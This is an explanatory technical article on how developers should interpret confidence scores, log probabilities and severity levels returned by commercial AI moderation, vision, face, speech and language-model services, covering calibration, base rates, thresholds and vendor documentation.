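# What confidence scores from AI vendors mean to the developers who build on them

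## What a confidence score can and cannot tell an integrator

An integrator is a developer or organisation that builds a product on an AI service run by another company, the vendor. The integrator's software sends the service an input, such as a photograph, a recording, a scanned invoice or a passage of text, and receives an output, often with a number attached. For example, a moderation service returns a score for each category of harmful content, and a face comparison service returns a similarity percentage. A confidence score is any such number that a service returns as a measure of certainty in an output, whether or not the number is a probability. Integrators use these scores to decide automatically what to accept, what to block and what to send to a person.

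A shop might let customers post photographs with their reviews but want to keep out pictures of weapons. It sends each photograph to a vendor's image service, which returns the label "weapon" and the score 0.90 for one of them. The shop can hide the photograph, publish it, or pass it to an employee. Vendors support the last option. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, an integrator can send every prediction below a chosen confidence to human reviewers. Nothing in the service's response establishes that 0.90 means a 90% chance that the photograph shows a weapon, although that is the natural reading and may be right.

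### From raw outputs to a number between 0 and 1

A classifier, the kind of model behind such a service, first computes a raw number for each label it knows. This raw number, the logit, can be of any size, positive or negative. Where several labels can apply to the same input, the usual next step is to pass each logit $z$ through the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 2.2 for "weapon" becomes 0.90, a logit of 0 becomes 0.50, and a large negative logit comes out close to 0. The scores for different labels are independent and need not add up to one. Where exactly one of $K$ labels has to be correct, the usual step is the softmax function, which turns all the logits into shares of a whole:

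$$\text{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5 for "weapon", "tool" and "toy" into scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Because the scores must add up to one, a classifier given a photograph of a sandwich also has to divide a total of one among these three labels. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the premise behind this the closed set assumption. For a model trained on cats and dogs, the implicit assumption is that no other classes exist.

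Language models also apply softmax, but to tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of labels. Some vendors return a token's log probability (logprob), which is the natural logarithm of its softmax value. For example, a probability of 0.90 has a logprob of about −0.105. A language model can also write a figure such as "90% sure" in its answer if the prompt asks for one. The model generates this figure as part of its text and does not calculate it with a softmax over possible answers.

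Neither formula includes how often the model has been right. The sigmoid turns a logit of 2.2 into a score of 0.90, but halving the logit gives 0.75 and doubling it gives 0.99. If the vendor halves or doubles every logit, the photographs stay in the same order. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses such rescaling to correct scores. Its method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant, which changes the scores without changing the predicted label.

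Training gives some reason to expect accurate confidence scores but doesn't guarantee them. The standard training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. In expectation, this penalty is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. But models train on finite data, and Guo and colleagues observed that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the penalty further by becoming more confident. On one standard image set, a 110-layer network's scores differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points, mostly because the network was overconfident.

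*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models tend to be underconfident rather than overconfident on images like those they trained on. Better accuracy did not bring better scores. ConvNeXt, a newer model, was right on 86.2% of images, with an average gap of 9.4 points between confidence and accuracy, while the older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8%, with a gap of 3.8. An integrator who does not know which model a service uses therefore cannot assume that its scores are too high or too low.

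### Order, probability and the vendor's cut-off

A score is calibrated when, among items scored $p$, a share $p$ turn out to be correct. Guo and colleagues write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the score. Of 100 predictions scored 0.80, about 80 should be right. The definition concerns groups of predictions, and Valdenegro-Toro stresses that nobody can check it on a single one. The shop's photograph either shows a weapon or it doesn't, and neither outcome refutes the 0.90.

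Ranking is a separate property. A service ranks well if true cases mostly score higher than false ones, whatever the scores are. Suppose two services process the same 300 photographs, which fall into three groups of 100:

| Photographs in the group that show a weapon | Score from service A | Score from service B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 30 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

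The two services put the photographs in exactly the same order, but of 100 photographs scored 0.90, 90 show a weapon at service A and only 70 at service B. A test of ranking alone will miss this difference. The usual measure of ranking, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that AUC stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. A vendor can therefore publish an excellent AUC for a service even if only 70% of the photographs it scores at 0.90 show a weapon.

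How much this matters depends on what the shop does with the score. If it hides every photograph scored 0.90 or higher, it hides 100 with service A, 10 of them wrongly, and 200 with service B, 40 of them wrongly. But if the shop has checked enough of service B's results to know this, it can raise its limit to 0.98 and make exactly the same decisions as it would with service A. Good ranking is enough for adjusting the limit this way, but not for weighing the score against the consequences of a mistake, comparing one vendor's 0.90 with another's, or picking a limit before any outcomes are known.

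Recalibration can restore those uses by fitting a function that converts a vendor's score into how often predictions with that score were correct. For service B, it would convert 0.98 to 0.90, 0.90 to 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.30. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on 30 tasks and found several that ranked well but were badly calibrated. XGBoost, a widely used method for tabular data, failed a statistical test of calibration in 96.7% of runs. Recalibration lowered its average test statistic from 8.70 to 1.26, below the failure threshold of 1.96, and reduced its AUC by only 0.6%.

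Poor ranking has no comparable remedy. Suppose a service gave every photograph the same score, equal to the overall share of photographs that show weapons. The score would be perfectly calibrated but of no use for choosing which photographs to hide, because any function of it would also give every photograph the same value.

Vendors often say little more about their scores than that a higher score means more confidence. OpenAI describes the category scores of its moderation service as values between 0 and 1 "where higher values denote higher confidence". AWS's *CustomLabel* reference has nearly the same definition for image labels, on a scale from 0 to 100. An integrator who reads either score as a percentage of correct answers is making an assumption that is not in the vendor's definition.

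A response can also include the vendor's own decision. OpenAI's moderation service returns a true-or-false flag for each category and one for the input as a whole, along with the scores. The decision is easier to overlook in AWS's image moderation, which returns only labels with a confidence of at least 50 percent unless the integrator sets a different minimum. With that default, an empty response means that no label reached 50 percent, so the integrator cannot tell a photograph that scored 49 from one that scored 2. A vendor's cut-off is useful to an integrator whose inputs and tolerance for mistakes resemble those the vendor had in mind, but the integrator usually cannot know whether they do.

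### Thresholds and the two kinds of mistake

An integrator's threshold is the score at which its system switches from one action to another. Say the shop hides photographs scored 0.90 or higher. A hidden photograph of a weapon is a true positive, and a hidden photograph of an umbrella is a false positive. A published photograph of a weapon is a false negative, and a published photograph of something harmless is a true negative. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* lesson warns against using 0.5 by default when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, or when what the system is meant to detect is rare.

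Three rates summarise the results at a given threshold. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the four counts, Google defines them as follows:

- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of hidden photographs that really show weapons.
- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of all weapon photographs that the shop hides.
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless photographs that the shop hides by mistake.

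Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. The best threshold for the shop depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, which is the subject of "Setting the threshold".

### Why rare cases make alerts less reliable

Recall and the false positive rate each describe one class of photograph, so they can stay put when the mix of photographs changes. Precision involves both classes and cannot. Suppose that at 0.90 the service has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the shop receives 10,000 photographs:

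| | 10% show weapons | 1% show weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon photographs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Weapons hidden (true positives) | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless photographs | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Harmless photographs hidden (false positives) | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 900 / 1,350 = 67% | 90 / 585 = 15% |

The model and the threshold are identical in both columns. In the first, two hidden photographs in three deserve it; in the second, fewer than one in six. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, gives the general formula, with $R$ for recall, $F$ for the false positive rate and $r$ for the base rate, the share of true cases among all inputs:

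$$\text{precision} = \frac{R \cdot r}{R \cdot r + F \cdot (1 - r)}$$

Measurements support the formula. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applied one detector to three pools of data. Precision was 100% when true cases made up the whole pool, 91% when they made up 82%, and 18.3% when they made up 10.5%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicts. Someone who tested the detector only on the first two pools could accurately report "about 95% precision" for them, but that is about five times the precision in the third. Commercial services have the same problem. For one set of laboratory images, *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* calculated that if one image in 200 were AI-generated, fewer than one in a hundred alerts from the detector Hive Moderation would be right.

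The base rate can determine which of two detectors an integrator should prefer. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several detectors. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high, and when 1% of the images in the stream were synthetic, its precision was 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that recall and the false positive rate stay the same on new data. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) studies models that look for flaws in software automation files. One model's benchmark rates implied a precision of 77.9% on a set of historical files, but the observed precision was 71.7% because the false positive rate had risen from 9.5% to 14.9%. The formula is good for a first estimate, but an integrator still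 needs labelled examples from its own traffic.

Base rates also change what a score means. Suppose the vendor calibrated its service on a test set in which half the photographs showed weapons. In that set, a score of 0.90 means the odds that a photograph shows a weapon are 9 to 1. The odds before scoring were 1 to 1, so the score multiplies them by nine. At the shop, where 10% of photographs show weapons, the starting odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by nine gives 1 to 1, so a score of 0.90 means a 50% chance. If 1% show weapons, the starting odds are 1 to 99 and 0.90 means about 8%. These figures assume that weapon photographs have the same distribution of scores in both places, and that harmless ones do too. Even if the vendor calibrated its service honestly, the shop would be wrong to read 0.90 as a 90% chance.

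### How a number changes meaning under the same name

Vendors replace their models, so many offer both snapshots, which are dated versions that the vendor promises not to change, and aliases, which are names that the vendor can point to a new model. In 2023, OpenAI explained that "gpt-4-0314" was a fixed version of GPT-4 and that "gpt-4" pointed to the latest version. The forum post *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes OpenAI as saying of the fixed versions that "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". An integrator who uses an alias gets a different model when the vendor moves the pointer, even if the integrator's code stays the same.

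OpenAI says in its moderation guide that it plans to continuously upgrade the model underlying "omni-moderation-latest", and that policies built on the category scores "may need recalibration over time".

Ordinary software checks will not catch such a switch. They test that the response has a field called "category_scores" and that the field holds numbers from 0 to 1, so any replacement model that ends in a sigmoid or softmax passes. OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* page lists changes in model behaviour between snapshots as compatible changes, which should not break a customer's code. If the vendor replaces service A with service B from the example above, the shop's code still runs without errors, but of every 100 photographs scored 0.90, the number it wrongly hides rises from 10 to 30. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) reports such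 shifts in labels and scores at a large vision service whose interface stayed the same.

The shop can watch for a replaced model by sending the service a reference set, a fixed set of labelled inputs, at intervals and checking whether the answers or scores have changed. A reference set will not reveal a change in what customers upload, because its mix of photographs is fixed. If weapons fall from 10% of uploads to 1%, precision drops from 67% to 15% but the reference set's scores stay the same. The shop will discover the drop only by checking a fresh sample of the uploads it has hidden.

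## Reading the documentation of moderation, vision, face, speech and document services

Developers first learn about a score from the vendor's definition, which is often a single sentence in the API reference. A useful definition would specify what event the score gives the probability of, what data the vendor measured it on, and whether the score will keep its meaning when the vendor changes the model.

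Developers can easily mistake which event a score refers to. Suppose a customer of the shop reviews a chef's knife and posts a photograph of it, and the service returns "weapon" with a score of 0.90. This might be the chance that the photograph contains an object the vendor counts as a weapon, the chance that it breaks the vendor's content policy, or the share of people who would call the knife a weapon if asked. The correct score for the same photograph could differ under each reading. The shop wants to know whether the photograph breaks its own rules, which is a fourth event that no vendor has measured.

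The data matter because a score can be accurate on the vendor's test images and far off on the shop's, as the base-rate arithmetic showed. An accurate definition of this year's score is also of limited use if the vendor can replace the model and keep the same response field.

### Probabilities, confidence and levels

Few vendors document their scores as probabilities. AWS does so for the labels that its image service, Rekognition, assigns to pictures. Its FAQs describe a beach photograph that scores 99 for "Water" and 35 for "Palm Tree", and conclude that the picture is more likely to contain water but no palm tree. This is consistent with reading the scores as probabilities, since 35% is less than an even chance. But the FAQs don't include figures on how often labels with those scores are correct. For labels in video, AWS's *minConfidence* reference describes the score differently, as "how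 certain Amazon Rekognition is" of a label.

Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity, is a borderline case. In its March 2020 technical definition of the service, Google lets developers request a PROBABILITY score but explains this score type only as a level of confidence.

Most vendors don't define their scores as probabilities. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes its scores as the model's confidence. Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, the reference for its Vision service, defines a label's score in five words. Google has deprecated an older, more clearly defined field, which gave the confidence that a picture labeled "Eiffel Tower" contained a tower, and now directs developers to the vaguer score. AWS's *CompareFaces* reference describes its score as a degree of resemblance between faces. Microsoft's transparency note for Azure Face explicitly says that its score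 is not a probability.

Other services return levels. Google's Vision service rates pictures for adult or violent content on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". AWS's Bedrock Guardrails, which screens the inputs and outputs of language models, does something similar. Microsoft's moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, returns levels that describe how harmful the content is rather than how sure the model is, according to *Harm categories*. Another Bedrock check, described in AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*, returns a number from 0 to 1 with "severity" in its name.

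| What the vendor documents | Vendor and field | Exact wording | Date of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | AWS, Rekognition label confidence | "indicates the probability that a given prediction is correct" | Undated |
| Probability in name only | Google, Perspective PROBABILITY score | "indicate level of confidence in the attribute label" | March 2020 |
| Confidence | OpenAI, moderation category score | "the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category" | Undated, current in 2026 |
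| Confidence, expressly not a probability | Microsoft, Azure Face recognition confidence | "not the same as the percentage likelihood that two faces match" | Undated |
| Similarity | AWS, Rekognition face similarity | "indicates how closely the faces match" | Undated |
| Unspecified score | Google Cloud, Vision label score | "Overall score of the result" | Undated |
| Confidence | Google Cloud, Vision text recognition | "Confidence of the OCR results for the word" | Undated |
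| Levels of likelihood | Google Cloud, Vision SafeSearch | "A bucketized representation of likelihood" | Undated |
| Levels of confidence | AWS, Bedrock Guardrails, Hate at HIGH | "the likelihood of the statement representing hateful content is high" | Undated |
| Strength of match | AWS, Bedrock severityScore | "A higher score indicates a stronger match to that category" | Undated |
| Levels of severity | Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety | "severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content" | 21 November 2025 |

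AWS's definition of label confidence is the only one here precise enough for results to prove it wrong. If an integrator finds that only 80 of 100 labels with a score of 99 are correct, the definition is wrong for that integrator's pictures. The same result would not contradict an "overall score" or a "level of confidence", because neither term specifies how often the output should be correct. Most of the pages are also undated, so an integrator who relies on a definition should save a dated copy.

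### OpenAI's moderation scores from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI has described the scores of its moderation service in at least three ways since launching it in 2022. In the older documentation, reproduced in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, OpenAI called them raw scores denoting the model's confidence that an input violates the company's policy, and said they "should not be interpreted as probabilities."

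On 26 September 2024 OpenAI released a new moderation model, built on GPT-4o, and reversed this advice. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the company had calibrated the scores, which "now more accurately represent the probability" that content violates the relevant policies and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". Both claims are relative to the earlier scores. OpenAI did not say how accurate the probabilities were, and it published no comparison of scores with outcomes. The figures in the announcement do not measure the accuracy of the probabilities. They show that, on an internal test in 40 languages, the new model improved on its predecessor by 42% overall, with gains in 98% of the languages.

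The current guide again calls the scores "confidence". It has dropped the old warning against reading them as probabilities, but it doesn't call them probabilities either. As the previous section noted, it also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as OpenAI upgrades the model. This doesn't strictly contradict the announcement, since a calibrated score is a kind of confidence, and scores can become more consistent from model to model yet shift enough that a threshold needs adjusting. But an integrator who set a threshold in 2024 based on the announcement would find less support for it in the current guide.

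The event being scored has also changed, from a violation of OpenAI's policies in the older documentation and the announcement to the presence of content in a category in the guide. The category "violence" covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film, which scores 0.86 for violence. That score is sensible under the guide's definition because the frame depicts violence, but a film review website would have no reason to remove it. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

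A score of 0 can mean that the model did not check the input for a category, rather than that it found a low probability. Seven of the thirteen categories, including harassment and sexual content involving minors, accept only text, and OpenAI says it will return 0 for them if an integrator sends an image alone. The guide's own example, however, shows a harassment score of about 0.001 for the film frame. A separate field lists the types of input that each score applies to, and in that example the list for harassment is empty. That field is a safer guide than the score to whether the model examined the image for a category.

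In June 2026 OpenAI published more evidence in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a short data sheet about the snapshot released in September 2024. It answers part of the question about data. The test set consisted only of samples from public data. The results cover only text, so a shop that moderates photographs can't use them to judge its own case. OpenAI ran the tests at the time of release, so they leave out any later datasets.

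The sheet gives one figure per category, the AUPRC, and no calibration figures. The AUPRC ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with hate at 0.790 and violence at 0.875.

### What AUPRC measures

AUPRC stands for the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, a tester starts with a threshold so high that the model flags nothing, lowers it step by step, and plots precision against recall at each step. A common way to calculate the area is average precision:

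$$\text{AP} = \sum_{n} (R_n - R_{n-1}) \, P_n$$

Here $P_n$ and $R_n$ are the precision and recall after the $n$-th step. The result is 1 if every true case scores higher than every false one.

Suppose two models score the same five posts, three of which break the rules:

| Post | Breaks the rules | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.20 |
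| 3 | No | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 5 | No | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Recall rises by a third at posts 1, 2 and 4, where precision is 1, 1 and 3/4. Average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92, for both models, because they put the posts in the same order. But model A's scores average 0.59, close to the 60% of posts that break the rules, while model B's average 0.12. A developer who took model B's scores for probabilities would expect fewer than one violation in the five posts, and the AUPRC would not reveal the error.

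In this respect AUPRC is like AUC, the ranking measure from the previous section, but unlike AUC it depends on the base rate. A model that orders posts at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of posts that are violations, which is about 0.5 if half are and about 0.02 if one in fifty is. OpenAI's sheet does not give this share for each category, so the 0.637 for threatening harassment may reflect a harder category, a rarer one, or both. An integrator cannot conclude from the higher score for sexual content, 0.950, that the model ranks that category better.

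The evidence OpenAI has published for its moderation scores since 2024 is about how well they rank content. OpenAI also says the scores approximate probabilities, which may well be true, but it has published no evidence for that in this period.

### How a vendor's claim grows in other people's documentation

Many developers never read OpenAI's guide because they use the service through other people's software. Mozilla's any-guardrail, for example, is a library that wraps OpenAI's moderation service and others. Its page *OpenAI Moderation* describes the output as "a calibrated per-category probability score", but omits OpenAI's comparative wording and its warning about recalibration. The page's benchmarks section has no results yet. The library also supports "text-moderation-latest", which belongs to an older line of models that OpenAI's announcement of calibrated scores did not cover.

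Mozilla's library then computes its own overall score, which is the highest of the category scores, and rejects any content that scores above 0.5 or that OpenAI has flagged. (OpenAI does not publish the cut-offs behind its flags, as discussed in "Setting the threshold".) Even if every category score were perfectly calibrated, the highest would not be the probability that the content violates at least one category. If a post has a 40% chance of being harassment and, independently, a 40% chance of promoting violence, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. The library's overall score is only 0.40, so the post passes unless OpenAI flags it. Real categories overlap, so the gap will usually be smaller. With calibrated scores, the overall score can understate the chance of a violation but never overstate it, because the chance of any violation is at least as high as the chance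 of the most likely one.

### Face services and the difference between a face and a match

A face comparison from Rekognition contains two scores that developers can easily mix up. "Confidence" refers to whether a box in the picture contains a face, and "similarity" to whether that face resembles the one in the source picture. A sharp photograph of a stranger can therefore have a confidence of 99.9, and a developer who checks that field for a match will see high numbers for nearly everyone. By default, AWS returns a similarity score only for faces that score at least 80%. It lists the others as unmatched, with a confidence score but no similarity score.

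AWS's pages make the confusion more likely. In an explainer on facial recognition, AWS treats "confidence scores" and "similarity scores" as two names for the same thing. Elsewhere it describes similarity as a statistical measure of how likely two faces are to belong to the same person, which encourages readers to treat the score as a probability. It then warns that even a score of 99% does not guarantee a match.

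AWS is more careful in its service card for face matching, which applies to the release current on 30 October 2024. AWS explains that the service crops each face, converts it into a vector (a list of numbers that represents the face) and compares the two vectors. A score of 0 implies very little similarity and 100 very high similarity. The customer decides what counts as a match. This procedure doesn't account for how many impostors a particular customer encounters, so the score could not be the probability of a match for every customer.

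The card also describes how AWS tests the service on pairs of pictures, some of the same person and some of different people. Testers choose a similarity threshold and count how many pairs of each kind fall on the correct side. In an outside evaluation, the laboratory iBeta used a threshold of 95 and high-quality, well-lit pictures of people in six demographic groups. Across the groups, the lowest share of matching pairs that scored above the threshold was 99.97185%, and the lowest share of non-matching pairs that scored below it was 99.99988%.

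These error rates are very low, but a score of 95 still isn't the probability that a match is right. The second figure means that about 1.2 in a million pairs of different people pass the threshold. An app that compares a selfie with one passport photograph will rarely be given such a pair. At the same rate, a search of a million strangers will produce about one false match on average, even when the person isn't in the collection. (Police searches, which "Setting the threshold" covers, are of this second kind.) If the person is in the collection and is matched, there will be one true match for every 1.2 false ones, so a match above 95 would be right less than half the time. Doorway cameras and blurred pictures would also change the rates, as AWS acknowledges by recommending that customers test on their own content.

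Microsoft avoids this problem in its transparency note, which states that a recognition score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two faces match. This helps developers more than a vague definition would, because it rules out a calculation that would otherwise look reasonable. The field names can still mislead developers, though. In Microsoft's *Face API* reference, the response to a verification request has a true-or-false field called "isIdentical" and a number called "confidence". Microsoft's face products also don't all use the same scale. *Using Face Check with Verified ID* has an example with a match confidence of 86.3 and a threshold of 70, on a scale that evidently doesn't end at 1. Dividing by 100 makes such a score look like one from Azure Face, but it doesn't establish that the two scores mean the same thing.

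### Levels of likelihood and levels of severity

Levels keep integrators from reading 0.90 as 90%, but integrators still have to find out what the levels measure. In Bedrock Guardrails they measure confidence, which is reported as NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH for each category, so one statement can rate HIGH for hate and LOW for insults. The integrator chooses a filter strength for each category instead of setting a minimum confidence directly. According to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* reference, a stronger filter is more likely to remove harmful content, so raising the strength lowers the confidence needed for the filter to act. The response described in AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* contains both the confidence and the filter strength, and anyone who analyses logs of these responses has to distinguish the two.

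Azure AI Content Safety grades the severity of harm instead. On its scale from 0 to 7 for text, Microsoft places "I hate cats" at 0 for hate and "Some people just need to be slapped" at 3 for violence. The right answer for the second sentence is 3 even if the model's confidence is total, and a 6 on an ambiguous post doesn't show how uncertain the model was. A developer weighing harm needs to know both its likelihood and its severity, and this service provides only the severity. Someone switching from OpenAI's scores to Azure's levels therefore has to decide how much harm to tolerate before converting a threshold of 0.8 into a level, even with plenty of data on both.

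Content Safety also has a shorter scale, with only the levels 0, 2, 4 and 6. It always uses this scale for images, and the integrator can choose it for text, in which case Microsoft rounds odd levels down, so 3 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 4. If a forum blocks posts rated 3 or higher and then switches to the shorter scale, a post that used to receive a 3 will receive a 2 and get through. The switch causes no error, and the model's assessment of the post hasn't changed.

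The name of Bedrock's severityScore field can be misleading. AWS defines the score as the strength of a match to a category and leaves the threshold to the customer, so it is more like OpenAI's category score than Microsoft's severity level. A developer who sorts the human review queue by this score to put the worst content first might get the clearest cases first instead.

### Text in documents and speech

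For optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text, Google's Vision service returns a confidence for each symbol, word, paragraph, block and page. The definitions differ only in the unit they name, and none of them specifies what counts as a correct result, which is obvious enough for a symbol but not for a page. If a page has 300 words and the service reads each one correctly with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, it will misread three words on average, and the chance of a page without any mistakes is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A page confidence of 0.99 could be accurate as an average over the words on such a page, but it would be far too high as the probability that the whole page is correct.

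An integrator who processes invoices usually cares about a few fields. The amount "1,284.50" has eight characters. If each has a 0.99 probability of being read correctly and errors are independent, the whole amount is right 92% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because errors cluster in smudged or badly lit areas. The service's own word confidence is a better starting point if outcomes support it. However, a system that looks for the total may read the subtotal without a single mistake, and the confidence of the text recognition does not cover whether it picked the right text. A document service that extracts named fields needs a separate score for that, and the integrator has to check which of the two scores a field called "confidence" contains.

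The same distinctions apply to speech recognition, where a score may belong to one word or to a whole utterance. As with documents, the service can only score what it returns. If a caller says "do not cancel my order" and the service drops the "not", every remaining word can correctly have a high score, while the missing word has no score at all. An integrator who sends only low-scoring words to a person for review will not catch this mistake, however well the vendor has calibrated the scores.

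### What vendors promise about stability

Most vendors promise to tell integrators about a new model, not to keep the scores stable. AWS updates Rekognition's label models frequently, and each label or image moderation response includes the model version. A developer who stores the version can see that the model has changed, but only once the new model is in use. For face matching, AWS warns that a change to the service may change its outputs and suggests periodic retesting.

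Microsoft is blunter about thresholds. Azure Face has an internal threshold for identifying people, which developers can override, but Microsoft's *Face API* reference states that a custom value is not guaranteed to work on other data or after an update to the algorithm. Developers who set their own threshold bear both risks.

Google Cloud makes the strongest commitment to stability, saying its likelihood levels are "intended to give clients highly stable results across model upgrades". Levels should help somewhat, because a score can change without changing the level. Google doesn't publish the boundaries between levels, but suppose "likely" covers every score from 0.6 to 0.8. An upgrade that moves a picture from 0.72 to 0.66 leaves its level alone, while one that moves it from 0.61 to 0.59 changes it. Google can also adjust the boundaries when it replaces the model, so its customers don't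 have to. But it doesn't publish a measure of how many pictures change level at an upgrade. Integrators also lose precision, because they can't place a threshold between "possible" and "likely".

### Perspective API, a documented probability about to disappear

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that developed Perspective, described the service's toxicity scores as probabilities. It told integrators that a score of 0.8 meant that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. This definition is unusually concrete, but it concerns readers' perceptions, so a comment could score 0.8 even if there were no fact about whether it is toxic.

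Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute that the scores correspond to agreement among annotators or to any other real-world quantity. They cite Jigsaw's technical documentation, which says the scores were normalised on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. They also found that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, while its instructions to annotators accepted either condition. The model therefore learned to predict something broader than the public definition.

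The balanced dataset matters most to publishers, because toxic comments rarely make up half of what they receive. Coral, a commenting system for news sites, shows such scores to people who have never seen the documentation. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* guide gives a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter who exceeds it gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version is still above 0.8, it goes to moderators, who see a "Toxic Probability Score" next to it. If 0.8 is exactly right on a balanced dataset, the base-rate correction from the previous section lowers it to about 17% on a site where 5% of comments are toxic, but the moderator still sees a probability of 80%.

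Hartmann and colleagues list further gaps that developers could not have found by reading the definition. The service scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit missing from the published documentation. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on a fixed version.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but it will stay active only until 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. Publishers that have spent years adjusting a threshold to Perspective's scores can't assume the same threshold will work with a replacement, because a score of 0.8 will then refer to a different model and test set, and quite possibly to a different definition of a toxic comment.

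## Log probabilities from language models: who returns them and how to use them

A publisher that loses Perspective at the end of December could ask a general language model whether each comment is toxic. The response would be text, perhaps just "yes", with no category score. Some vendors can also return the log probability of each token in the answer. For a one-word answer, that log probability is the closest equivalent to a classifier's score, but the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer it.

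### What a logprob measures

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far, and the service picks a token. Raising $e$ to the picked token's logprob gives its probability, so a logprob of 0 means 100%, and more negative values mean less likely tokens.

Together AI hosts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Log probabilities*, it asked one of them for the top three things to do in New York. The first token of the reply, "New", had a logprob of −0.396, which is a probability of 67%. The next token, "York", had a probability of 99.9998%. These probabilities don't measure the quality of the travel advice. "New" got 67% because the model could have opened its reply in other ways, and "York" got close to 100% because hardly anything else fits after "New" in an answer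 to this question.

A token can have a low probability because the model could word its reply in more than one way. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a set of worked examples that the company has since archived, asked GPT-4o mini to complete the sentence "My least favorite TV". The token "show" got 56%, and OpenAI's code put it in the low-confidence group, which covered anything under 60%. Nearly all the rest, 44%, went to "My", presumably because the model might start by repeating the sentence. Excluding "My", "show" had 99.9% of the remaining probability, so the model's uncertainty was almost entirely about the form of its reply.

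A high probability can also accompany a doubtful answer. OpenAI gave the model a short article on Ada Lovelace and asked whether it contained enough information to answer various questions, including which concepts Lovelace built with Charles Babbage. OpenAI classified that question as one the article only partially covers, but the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%. OpenAI concludes that confidence measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct.

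A logprob measures how likely the model was to write a particular token at that point in the text. It indicates whether a statement is true only to the extent that training has made true continuations more likely than false ones. That extent varies by model and task, as "Testing a score against real outcomes" shows.

### One label, worked through

Logprobs are easiest to interpret when the answer is a single label from a short list. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a tutorial for Google's developers, has Gemini classify the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The integrator can ask for between 1 and 20 alternatives at each token, and the example asks for three:

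| Token | Logprob | Probability | Share among the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 0.9788 | 0.988 |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.0081 | 0.008 |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.0036 | 0.004 |
| All other tokens | not returned | 0.0095 | |

The three labels' probabilities add up to 0.9905, so slightly under 1% of the probability is on tokens the response doesn't list. Dividing each label's probability by 0.9905 (renormalising) raises "Neutral" from 0.979 to 0.988.

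Whether to renormalise depends on what the other tokens are. Some may be variants of the same label. In one of OpenAI's examples, the runner-up to "Technology" was a second token that also prints as "Technology", and in another the runner-up to "Politics" was "Polit". An integrator should add the probabilities of such variants to that of the label they stand for. Other tokens may begin an answer that isn't on the list, such as "Mixed", and renormalising then hides how likely such answers were. If the three labels had probabilities of 0.36, 0.02 and 0.02, renormalising would give the first label 0.90, even though the model would write something else 60% of the time. It helps to store the labels' total probability next to the renormalised figure.

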